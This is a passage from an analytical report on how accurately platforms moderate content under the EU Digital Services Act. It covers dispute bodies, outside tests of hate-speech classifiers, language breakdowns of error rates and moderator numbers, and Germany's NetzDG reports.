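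Sullivan and colleagues trace the problem to an experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. In a laboratory game that imitated content moderation, outside review made providers' decisions more accurate. But the review was binding, complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won, and platforms paid the dispute body only if they lost. The European Commission's first draft of the DSA used this fee model. In the final law, lawmakers made decisions non-binding, partly because critics feared a private court system, and reduced the user's fee to an optional, nominal one.

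In practice, dispute bodies no longer charge users a fee. Users can choose between bodies, so one that charges loses cases to free ones. The Appeals Centre announced a fee of five euros but never collected it, an Italian body dropped its ten-euro fee, and Hungary reduced its fee to zero in March 2026. Platforms pay whatever the outcome, so Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards volume instead of quality.

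They have a point, since the Appeals Centre charges platforms for each dispute it decides. If that includes defaults, it earns money from decisions that require no review of content. A dispute body might also attract more users by ruling in their favor. But the Appeals Centre agreed with platforms on about two thirds of the suspensions it could review and 69% of the posts that users had reported as misinformation, so it doesn't seem to be trying to please complainants. Platforms could also prevent most default decisions by sending the Centre the disputed content.

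Platforms' stated reasons for not sharing material include being unable to find a post, the case falling outside Article 21, and data protection. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), by the technology industry association CCIA, points out that the DSA does not define "good faith" and that privacy law requires companies to share as little personal data as possible. The ODS Network replies that the duty to cooperate provides a legal basis for sharing, and that reviewers need context as well as the disputed item. For a comment, that means the thread and the video it refers to.

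The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, supports parts of both sides' case. External researchers consulted dispute bodies, platforms and national regulators for the study. They concluded that the system works and is still developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical connections and cooperation in good faith. They identified problems with eligibility, the exchange of case information, fees, the implementation of decisions, and how platforms tell users that dispute bodies exist ("signposting"). The study does not assess whether any very large platform has broken the law.

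Several of these problems also make the number of cases a poor guide to how many mistakes a platform makes. Eligibility rules and signposting affect who brings a case, and the exchange of information determines whether anyone can review it. The Appeals Centre attributes its many disputes about Facebook largely to Meta's clear signposting. It also praised Pinterest's signposting, but by March 2026 it had received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest.

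### Recurring mistakes and the missing label

Individual cases are better evidence of how moderation goes wrong than of how often it does. Facebook removed a picture of a man examining himself for testicular cancer, although its nudity rule has an exception for self-examination. It also suspended a group that discussed the medical merits of prescription drugs, although its rules allow such discussion. Meta removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta requires. Platforms also removed news reports merely for mentioning a terrorist organisation. In each case, the post contained or seemed to contain a forbidden subject, and the platform overlooked the context or exception that made the post acceptable.

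Some overturned decisions are less clearly mistakes. A French user reported a Facebook post claiming that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta found no violation, but the Appeals Centre recommended removal, citing Meta's stated reasons for its policy and the company's principles of voice, dignity and safety. A classifier that had learned only the detailed rule could have applied it correctly and still had its decision overturned.

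Neither kind of case yields an overall error rate, because users and campaign groups chose which decisions to dispute, and platforms then determined which disputes reviewers could examine. The cases are also few. The Appeals Centre receives 43,000 disputes a year, roughly one for every 2,000 complaints made to very large platforms at the rate they reported for late 2025.

The cases don't separate software errors from human ones either. The Appeals Centre mentions satire that automated systems removed, but its overturn rates combine decisions by classifiers and by people. For removals, dispute bodies could easily separate the two. Platforms must disclose in the statement of reasons any part that software played, so a body could ask users to submit that statement with their dispute form and publish one overturn rate for automated removals and another for the rest.

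## What outsiders find when they test moderation with labelled content

Dispute bodies see only the cases that users bring and platforms agree to share. Researchers can avoid both limits by choosing the posts themselves. They have people label each post as a violation or as harmless, then observe what a moderation system does with it. If the posts are a random sample, researchers can also count violations that nobody reported.

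Most of these tests concern hate speech. The results are much worse than the figures platforms report, but part of the gap comes from the choice of posts and from different definitions of a violation.

### Sending labelled text to commercial services

Several companies offer moderation software as an online service. A website sends the service a comment and receives scores for categories such as hate or threats, so researchers can test it without seeing its code.

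Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five of these services during 2024. They used four public datasets of texts that people had labelled as hateful or not, in roughly equal numbers. For each service, they chose the score categories that best matched the dataset's definition of hate, used the highest score among them, and compared the service's verdict with the label. The table covers three of the datasets. The first figure in each cell is the share of non-hateful texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

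| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary) | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

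The results depend as much on the dataset as on the service. Perspective flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts in one dataset and 42.3% in another.

Error rates also depend on the threshold. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in the fourth dataset, ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written texts with implicit hate. But given a random hateful text and a random harmless one, Perspective would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts.

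Hartmann and colleagues tested what triggers false alarms by changing only the group named in a sentence and comparing the scores. Sentences with the word "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences about the majority group. This is strong evidence that the services react to the words themselves, because the comparison does not depend on anyone's judgment of whether a sentence is hateful.

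The researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Between 6% and 9% of the false alarms, depending on the service, were counter-speech, such as the deleted comment in which a woman quoted abuse she had received. The reviewers also disagreed with some of the labels, judging 2–13% of the supposed false alarms hateful and 7–12% of the supposed misses harmless. They were unsure about another 9–18%, so a noticeable part of the measured error may come from the datasets' labels.

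Newer models still make errors when meaning depends on context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how models handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. Both moderation models and general-purpose models had low agreement with human judgments, and people also found these cases difficult. Giving the models definitions improved some judgments and made others worse. The closure of Perspective, which prompted *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), will soon make it impossible to check the older results in full.

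*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, by using bots to send labelled messages through it. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate it flagged 6.8%, which suggests that it relies heavily on slurs.

None of these tests shows how often a flag would be wrong on a real platform, where far fewer than half of all posts are hateful. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, corrects for this difference. The service's detector for social engineering (tricking people into revealing information, for example) caught 92.5% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, 95.7% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same detection and error rates would mean that about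 18% of flags were correct. *SITO* reports a cautious lower limit of 8.3%, which allows for the small sample of 237 texts.

The same correction lowers Perspective's precision on Civil Comments. It was 96% on the balanced dataset, but would be about 19% if 1% of comments were hateful and 6.5% if 0.29% were.

### Scoring classifiers on ordinary posts

That correction assumes that harmless posts on a platform are as hard to judge as those in the dataset. To check this, researchers have to label ordinary posts, nearly all of which are harmless.

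Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *HateDay* from all 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, before Twitter became X. They drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled each sampled tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

The study scored publicly available models by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. The models averaged 87.2% on short sentences written to probe known weaknesses and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the real tweets. Ranking those tweets at random would score about 0.7%, the same as the base rate. Results varied by language and country, but in every one, the best model had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%.

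Many false alarms came from insults and swearing that did not target a protected group. Such language was between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hate speech and made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Academic datasets contain a smaller share of it, so a model can do well on them without learning to distinguish it from hate speech.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same day, covers 540,000 tweets and also tests a more recent language model, GPT-5.1. The model caught most hate speech only when it also flagged a great many harmless tweets.

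The 2026 study found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Different definitions of hate probably explain much of the difference from *HateDay*. *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German tweets, while the labellers in the 2026 study applied Twitter's own hate speech policy. A classifier that flagged "Greens are vermin", an example from *HateDay*, could be correct under *HateDay*'s definition but wrong under Twitter's policy.

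The best models placed about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, that would be 3,200, of which about 145 are hateful. Software that deleted all 3,200 would have a precision of roughly 4.5% and would still miss about half of the hate speech.

The same ranking is useful if people review the tweets before X acts on them. The researchers simulated this by putting high-scoring, popular tweets first in the queue. With X's reported number of moderators, reviews would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate speech. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would cost around 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue. These costs depend heavily on assumptions about wages and reviewing time, but they suggest that staffing limits moderation of hate speech at least as much as software does.

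### Checking what platforms did with the posts

Platforms may do better than the public models because they have private models and can also use information such as a user's history or the rest of a conversation. Researchers can test this indirectly by looking at what happened to the posts.

For the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues looked up the tweets again after five months and found that 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. Twitter removed fewer than that, because some users delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, accounted for 8.6%. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable harmless ones, depending on the statistical model. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 points for adult content.

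These results describe the old Twitter, since the researchers attribute most of the enforcement they saw to the team in place before the company changed hands in October 2022. The best recent evidence about a working platform comes from Bluesky, a smaller network that publishes a log of the labels its moderation service attaches to posts. Bluesky hides some labelled posts by default and puts a warning on others. Because the posts are also public, outsiders can judge the content behind each decision, which the DSA's Transparency Database does not allow.

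*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used two samples from 2025. It measured precision on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and recall on 1,000 random posts from the whole network. Two of the researchers judged each post against Bluesky's published policies, and a third settled disagreements.

The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts. They agreed on 90.3% for labels that software mostly applies, such as pornography, and 75.5% for labels that mostly involve people, such as threats. The researchers sampled about the same number of posts for each of nine labels, but 71% of the posts with these labels in their data were labelled as pornography. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises the agreement rate to about 95%.

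Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to mistakes by the researchers. They judged replies without seeing the conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen. They agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of original posts but only 71.5% of replies. They agreed on 51% of posts labelled "rude", nearly all of which were replies.

Recall was much lower. Bluesky had labelled only six (22%) of the 27 unsafe posts that the researchers found in the random sample. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 11% to 41%. Seventeen of the 27 were types of post that Bluesky leaves mainly to human moderators, who had labelled none of them. Software should have caught the other ten, and it caught six of them.

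Bluesky's software labels images by applying its own rules to scores from Hive, a commercial service. For example, it adds the self-harm label if Hive's score for self-harm is at least 0.96. To see why the software misses posts, the researchers collected 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 36 that they considered unsafe. In 22 cases, a relevant score was fairly high but below the threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave a high score in a category that Bluesky's rules don't cover.

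These misses therefore depended partly on Bluesky's thresholds and rules. Bluesky may also have chosen not to label some of the ignored categories, which include cleavage and shirtless men. The researchers ran the images through a published 2024 copy of the rules, which reproduced 92.6% of Bluesky's labels, so the current rules may differ slightly.

### Deleted comments and national law

That study used Bluesky's own policies as its standard. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, instead judged deleted comments against criminal law in *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). In June and July 2023, shortly before the DSA began to apply to large platforms, it monitored 60 large media and political pages on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden. For two weeks in each country, its software collected comments every eight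 to ten minutes and recorded which ones later disappeared.

Of 1.28 million comments, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared. Legal experts judged samples of 811 to 1,000 of these for each platform and country, and found that between 87.5% (YouTube in France) and 99.7% (Facebook in Germany) were lawful. The think tank concluded that removing lawful content may be a bigger problem than leaving illegal content online. Its data are not enough to test this, because nobody checked how many of the remaining comments were illegal.

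A lawful comment can still break a platform's terms. On the Swedish Facebook pages, 94.6% of the deleted comments were lawful, but 29.5% of all deleted comments were spam. The error rate is 94.6% if every deletion of a lawful comment counts as a mistake, and about 65% if deleting spam is correct. It would fall further if lawful insults and hate speech also broke the rules.

Even 65% would not be an error rate for Facebook's software, because the study could not distinguish comments deleted by the platform from those deleted by the page's owner or the commenter. "General expressions of opinion", with no attack, hate or spam, made up 56–83% of the deleted comments, and some commenters may have deleted their own just because they noticed a typo. The data probably also miss many of the fastest automated removals, since a comment that software deletes within seconds can disappear between two rounds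 of collection.

### Reporting hate speech and waiting for a response

Civil-society groups test platforms by finding posts they consider illegal, reporting them and recording whether the platform removes them. The European Commission has organised such tests since 2016 under a code of conduct on illegal hate speech. According to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025), the Commission wanted the tests to give companies an incentive to keep their promise to review most reports within 24 hours.

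The code is now part of the DSA framework, and the first exercise under the revised version took place in November and December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that 41 organisations from 24 EU countries sent 3,356 notices, and that platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content.

The rate was 71% in 2020, according to EUbusiness. The Commission then considered 70–80% satisfactory, since some reported content is not illegal. The method has since changed too much for comparison, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), so the drop to 60.6% does not show that platforms have become worse.

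INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, coordinated the exercise. Its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for more than 2,000 of the cases. INACH's members reported some posts as ordinary users and others through channels for trusted partners.

| Platform | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a trusted partner's report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 61.6% | 66.7% |
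| Facebook | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| X | 53% | 52.6% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| YouTube | 26.9% | – |

Meta removed posts less often when trusted partners reported them. The Slovak group digiQ, whose data INACH had not yet included, found a large difference in the other direction. According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that digiQ reported through expert channels. INACH's *DigiQ's Report on Notice and Action mechanism under Article 16* describes a separate test of ordinary reports, in which Facebook removed 6.1% and Instagram 12.1%. Groups may use each channel for different kinds of posts, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the channel.

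Platforms and reporters also disagree about which notices should count. TikTok received 362, but only 241 were considered valid. If a platform removed 170 posts, its removal rate would be 47% of 362 notices but 71% of 241. All participating platforms except X disputed a significant share of cases or classed them as errors, often because the reporter had used the wrong channel. Some platforms also blocked posts only in certain countries or made them less visible, which makes removals harder to count.

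None of these rates measures a classifier's recall. The reporters could only find posts that were still online, so software had already missed them or the platform had decided to keep them. A platform with excellent software might have a low removal rate because mostly borderline cases were left for reporters to find.

### Outside estimates and platforms' own figures

The closest comparison between outside and self-reported figures is between Bluesky and the first reports on the EU's common template:

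| System | Who judged the posts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, automated moderation, late 2025 | X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Facebook, automated moderation, late 2025 | Meta | 96% | 52% |
| Bluesky, mostly automated labels, 2025 | Singh and colleagues | 90% | 60% (6 of 10 posts) |
| Bluesky, all labels, 2025 | Singh and colleagues | 84% | 22% (6 of 27 posts) |

A platform's software can plausibly have high precision overall. Bluesky's precision is about 95% when weighted by how often it uses each label, close to Facebook's 96%. Both figures depend on the mix of material, because software identifies pornography much more reliably than hate speech. High overall precision is therefore compatible with the very low precision of public models on random tweets.

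Bluesky's recall of 60% was measured on only ten posts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, a range that includes Facebook's 52%. X's recall of 98.7% is far higher than any outside estimate for a working platform, but X's test set seems to have consisted mostly of violations.

Random samples of ordinary posts would make the comparison fairer, but they require a lot of labelling. At a base rate of 0.29%, researchers must label about 34,500 posts to find 100 hateful ones, which means more than 100,000 judgments if three people label each post. *HateDay* has only 31 hateful tweets among the 20,000 labelled for Kenya.

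The labels are also uncertain. All three labellers agreed on 93.4% of the tweets in *HateDay*, but the tweets they disagreed on outnumbered those finally classed as hateful by about nine to one. Many of these disagreements were presumably about whether a tweet was offensive or harmless, which doesn't affect the count of hate speech. Others do affect it. The hateful tweets that the models missed were especially likely to be ones the labellers had disagreed on.

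## How error differs between languages

Classifiers learn from examples, and far more examples exist in English than in Maltese or Latvian. Researchers call languages with little digital text "low-resource" and expect classifiers to make more mistakes in them. The DSA was meant to make such differences visible, but the published figures don't yet show which languages get worse moderation. Several platforms reported by country instead of language, and in Meta's figures, a language's rank on Facebook is unrelated to its rank on Instagram. The number of moderators differs much more clearly between languages, but it measures a platform's capacity rather than its errors.

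### What platforms publish by language

The table shows how the large social media platforms broke down their accuracy figures for the second half of 2025, according to Trujillo and colleagues. The last column comes from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* ("A glossy picture of transparency"), a 2026 report by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, published by Denmark's research ministry.

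| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy figures | Official EU languages with at least one moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | All 24 languages | 23 |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages (disputed) | 12 |
| X | 7 languages | 9 |
| TikTok | By country | 22 |
| YouTube | By country | 23 |
| Snapchat | By country | 13 |
| Pinterest | None | 8 |

Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about whether LinkedIn reported by language or by country. In their main analysis, they list it among the platforms that reported by language and add that its interface supports only 15 EU languages. In their assessment of each platform, they criticise it for reporting by country. The first version is more likely to be right because it is more detailed.

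If LinkedIn did report on 22 languages, it had no moderators for at least ten of them. Meta reported on Irish but had no Irish-speaking moderators. The companies may have relied on translation, contractors or successful appeals to judge whether the software was right in those languages, and each method would produce a different kind of error figure.

Meta also reported its automation overturn rate (the share of automated removals it later reversed) by language for the first half of 2025. On Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. On Instagram, it ranged from 6.1% for Spanish to 22.1% for Danish (Meta, 2025).

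| Language | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Irish | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 12.2% |

Instagram's figures fit the expectation that software does better in widely used languages. Its five lowest error rates are for Spanish, Italian, English, German and Portuguese. On Facebook, four of those five languages have rates well above the average, while Slovenian, Romanian, Irish and Estonian have the lowest.

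### Why the two rankings disagree

Across all 24 languages, the correlation between the Facebook and Instagram rates is about −0.14, so a language's rate on one platform barely predicts its rate on the other. The two platforms share guidelines, infrastructure and moderators, according to Trujillo and colleagues, so if Meta's software were simply bad at Italian, Italian should rank badly on both.

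Differences in content may explain part of the disagreement. Italian speakers may post different things on Facebook than on Instagram, and Meta's tools make more mistakes with some kinds of content than with others. Meta also reviews nudity without regard to language, so some of the reversals counted in an "Italian" rate may be unrelated to the language.

The overturn rate also depends on how many mistakes Meta discovers. Speakers of a language with few moderators might lose more of their justified appeals, which would make the software look more accurate in that language.

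Chance probably matters too, at least for the smallest languages. Meta doesn't publish the number of removals per language. If it had removed 1,000 Maltese posts, a rate of 24.7% would have a margin of error of almost three percentage points. A margin that size could explain the gap between Maltese and Italian but not the one between Maltese and Slovenian. The margin would be wider if many reversals had a common cause. For example, one wrong entry in Meta's list of banned images can lead to hundreds of removals, and Meta may reverse them all at once.

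Dutch and Danish are the best candidates for a real problem because their rates are high on both platforms. But users may complain more often in these languages, or reviewers may be better at correcting mistakes. Meta could find out by having Danish speakers check a random sample of Danish removals, including those that nobody contested.

### Which language a post counts under

The common template assigns a post to the language of the part that breaks the rules. Checkstep's *User languages and the Digital Services Act* points out that a platform can do this only if it links each automated decision to the offending part of the post and to the right language. The problem is real, though Checkstep sells moderation software and so has an interest in making it sound demanding.

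Posts in more than one language are hardest to assign to a language when they were wrongly removed, because no part of them broke the rules. Suppose a user adds a Maltese caption to an English video and the software removes the post by mistake. The platform could count the error under the language of the words the software flagged, if the software recorded them. If the platform counts the error under both languages instead, precision falls for both, but much more for Maltese because it has far fewer posts.

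Platforms that report by country avoid this problem but create a bigger one, because countries don't correspond to languages. Snapchat used country as a substitute for language, explaining that it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, while German is split among Germany, Austria, Belgium and other countries. A country's figure can hide low precision in a minority language. For example, if 90% of a country's automated removals are in its main language, with a precision of 97%, and 10% are in a minority language, with a precision of 70%, the country's overall precision is 94.3%.

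An older edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report*, covering April to September, shows how hard country data are to interpret. A table in the report shows how many times X limited a post's reach for hateful conduct.

| Country | Software, on X's own initiative | Moderators, after a user report | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 16,268 | 4,130 | 3.9 |
| Italy | 11,250 | 7,232 | 1.6 |
| Slovakia | 1,566 | 280 | 5.6 |

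X's software acted more often in Ireland than in Italy, which has about eleven times as many people. After user reports, moderators acted more often in Italy. The software could be better at recognising hate speech in English than in Italian, but Slovakia, where English isn't the main language either, has an even higher ratio of software actions to actions after user reports than Ireland. Slovak users may post a lot in English, or they may rarely report posts. X's table doesn't include the language of the posts, so it isn't enough to show whether language explains these differences.

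### What a sample of 50 can show

If reviewers check 50 automated removals in Maltese and find that 48 were right, precision is 96%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%, so the true share of wrong removals could be from about one in a hundred to one in seven. If 45 of 50 removals in Latvian were right, precision would be 90%, but the six-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance.

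Comparing 24 languages makes it more likely that some will score differently by chance. Suppose true precision is 96% in every language and a platform samples 50 removals in each. There is about a 70% chance that at least one language will score 90% or lower, and another will almost certainly score 100%. A reader would then see a gap of at least ten points between the best and worst languages, even though the software worked equally well in all of them.

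To distinguish reliably between 96% and 93% precision, a platform would need to check about 900 removals in each language, or nearly 22,000 in all. That is a small number for a company that removes millions of posts. Some languages may have fewer than 900 removals, but reviewers could then check all of them, which would eliminate sampling error for that period.

Readers can't work out these margins from the accuracy figures alone because the template doesn't require a sample size. They also can't use the number of removals per language as a rough guide because, as Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes, platforms report moderator numbers by language but moderation decisions only for the EU as a whole.

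Measuring recall in a small language is much harder. If hate speech is as rare in Maltese as in the random tweets from 2022, Meta's only Maltese-speaking moderator, reviewing one post every 30 seconds, would need about 290 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work, to find 100 hateful posts.

### Equal precision, unequal recall

Even a perfectly measured precision can hide a large disparity. In this invented example, 100,000 comments in each of two languages contain the same amount of harassment:

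| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that break the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Automated removals | 500 | 50 |
| Correct removals | 480 | 48 |
| Precision | 96% | 96% |
| Recall | 48% | 4.8% |

The software has the same precision in both languages, but people who write in language B see 952 harassing comments that it missed, compared with 520 in language A. It also wrongly removes fewer harmless comments in language B, 2 compared with 20. A report that counted only wrongful removals would make it look as if the software serves language B better.

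The way platforms introduce classifiers can produce this pattern. Before X launches an automated tool, reviewers check a test sample to confirm that it is precise enough. Suppose a classifier separates harassment from harmless comments less well in Hungarian than in English. The company can still reach its precision target in Hungarian by raising the classifier's threshold so that it acts only on the most obvious cases. Precision then looks similar in both languages, and the classifier's weakness in Hungarian shows up almost entirely as lower recall.

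If a platform has no classifier for a language, it makes no automated removals in that language, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. An empty cell in a transparency report could therefore mean either that the platform doesn't measure errors in that language or that its software doesn't moderate it.

Recall is the more important figure when comparing languages, but it is also the easiest to inflate through the choice of test set. If a platform tests mainly on posts that users have reported, recall will look best in languages whose speakers seldom report what the software missed.

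### How many moderators can read each language

Moderators supply many of the labels used to train classifiers, and they judge cases that the software can't decide. The Danish centre compiled these numbers from the reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram share Meta's moderators.

| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat | LinkedIn | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 308 | 1,321 | 3,543 | 1,123 | 1,460 | 1,088 |
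| Spanish | 2,961 | 336 | 533 | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| French | 704 | 421 | 266 | 253 | 19 | 55 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 316 | 89 | 15 | 43 |
| Italian | 433 | 234 | 255 | 51 | 12 | 1 |
| Polish | 126 | 50 | 291 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
| Romanian | 90 | 71 | 183 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 62 | 28 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 24 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Latvian | 2 | 5 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
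| Irish | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Differences within a column are more reliable than differences between columns, because platforms count moderators differently. Meta's 308 English moderators seem to be only those who work exclusively in English, since Meta reported that all its moderators are proficient in English. X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. YouTube reported another 6,024 moderators who work without regard to language, but did not explain what they do.

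The template now sets the minimum proficiency at B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale. It doesn't require platforms to report working hours, and a moderator who speaks Danish, Swedish and English can count three times. The figures are therefore more useful for finding gaps in coverage than for measuring how much work moderators do in each language.

One of the clearest gaps in language coverage is X's shortage of Italian-speaking moderators. Its older report listed one moderator whose main language was Italian and two who had it as a secondary language. In the same six months, X's moderators removed about 18,000 posts in Italy, or about 100 a day, after users reported them for abuse or violent speech. They also reviewed the reports they rejected. Some of the removed posts were presumably in other languages, but moderators who don't speak Italian probably judged many of the rest,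 perhaps with the help of machine translation. If X uses such judgments as reference labels, any accuracy figure for Italian would be unreliable.

In Denmark, Snapchat has 21 Danish-speaking moderators per million users, TikTok 7, Facebook 6 and YouTube 3, although YouTube's figure is probably too low because YouTube counts accounts rather than people as users. Since 2023, Snapchat has increased its Danish team from 15 to 56, while TikTok has cut its team from 27 to 11.

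Languages with more moderators per user don't clearly have lower overturn rates. For 14 languages whose EU speakers live mostly in one country, Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 imply between 3 moderators per million Facebook users (Latvian) and 24 (Croatian). The correlation between this number and Facebook's overturn rate is only about −0.2. For example, Meta had about 7 moderators per million users for Romanian and 9 for Italian, yet the overturn rates were 6.0% and 23.1%. A larger team may help train better software, which would lower the rate, but it may also find and reverse more mistakes, which would raise it.

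*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a 2025 study by Tonneau and colleagues based on DSA data, compares the number of moderators with the volume of content in each language. By this measure, languages of the Global South had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. In countries where an official language had no moderators on X, such languages accounted for an average of 31% of tweets, which suggests that the gap is not limited to a few rarely used languages.

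In its latest report, Meta listed about 5,900 EU moderators for the first half of 2026, almost a quarter fewer than the roughly 7,700 in its previous report, according to Social Media Today. Meta has said that it plans to replace human moderators with AI systems.

The total doesn't show which languages lost moderators. Spanish and Portuguese speakers made up more than 60% of the earlier total, and many of them also moderate posts from Latin America. Cutting their numbers might have little effect on users in the EU, whereas Latvian has only two moderators and would lose half its team if one left. The number of moderators for a language can also change a lot while the total stays fairly stable. Between the first and second halves of 2025, Meta cut its Croatian team from 56 to 28 and expanded its Italian team from 343 to 433.

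### Languages the breakdown leaves out

The DSA requires a breakdown only for the 24 official EU languages, so there is a row for Irish but none for Arabic, Turkish, Russian or Catalan, although millions of people in the EU speak them. Meta says it has additional reviewers for posts in other languages and that its teams cover more than 80 languages, but its EU table doesn't include these additional reviewers. The Media Leader, in its coverage of the workforce study, reported that most platforms gave moderator numbers only for EU languages.

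The Transparency Database doesn't fill this gap because its language field is optional. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta question how well platforms' fast, uniform automated enforcement can handle low-resource languages. Even a rule enforced the same way everywhere can produce many more mistakes in one language than in another.

Independent tests suggest that the languages missing from the DSA tables are among those with the most errors. *HateDay* tested publicly available models on tweets in several languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and the models did especially badly in non-European languages. Platforms' own classifiers may do better, but the DSA tables would not show whether they do.

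An older case shows that moderation can make opposite errors in two languages. At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR reviewed how the company had moderated posts during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. Its 2022 report concluded that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also found that Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. The review describes Meta's systems in 2021, so it can't show how they perform now.

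The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, has since studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. These studies rely largely on surveys and interviews, so they don't provide error rates, but they help explain how mistakes arise, for example when speakers mix languages or when moderators judge a dialect they don't speak well. A single figure for Arabic would hide the dialect problem, because a platform could report good precision for Arabic as a whole and still misread much of what Moroccans or Algerians write, particularly if most of its test posts came from Egypt or the Gulf.

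## What national laws and child-protection rules add

Many laws besides the DSA make platforms publish moderation figures. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists separate reports under laws in Germany, Austria, India, South Korea, Türkiye and Texas, among others. Reports under the German and Indian laws give counts of complaints and removals but no error rates. In the UK, the regulator decides what the reports must contain.

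The EU's temporary rules on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) explicitly require companies to report their error rate, which a standard form defines. Five companies filed figures for 2023 and 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Only Google and Yubo, a livestreaming app open to users aged 13 and over, used a calculation close to that definition, and together they accounted for less than 1% of the cases detected.

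### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as the NetzDG, took effect in October 2017. Social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. The first reports, for the first half of 2018, contained these figures:

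| Platform | Items users complained about | Removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |

The last column shows how often the platform agreed with the person who complained. We can learn little about the software from a rejected complaint, because the software may have been right to leave the post up. The removed items are more informative, because each was online until someone complained, but they aren't enough to calculate recall.

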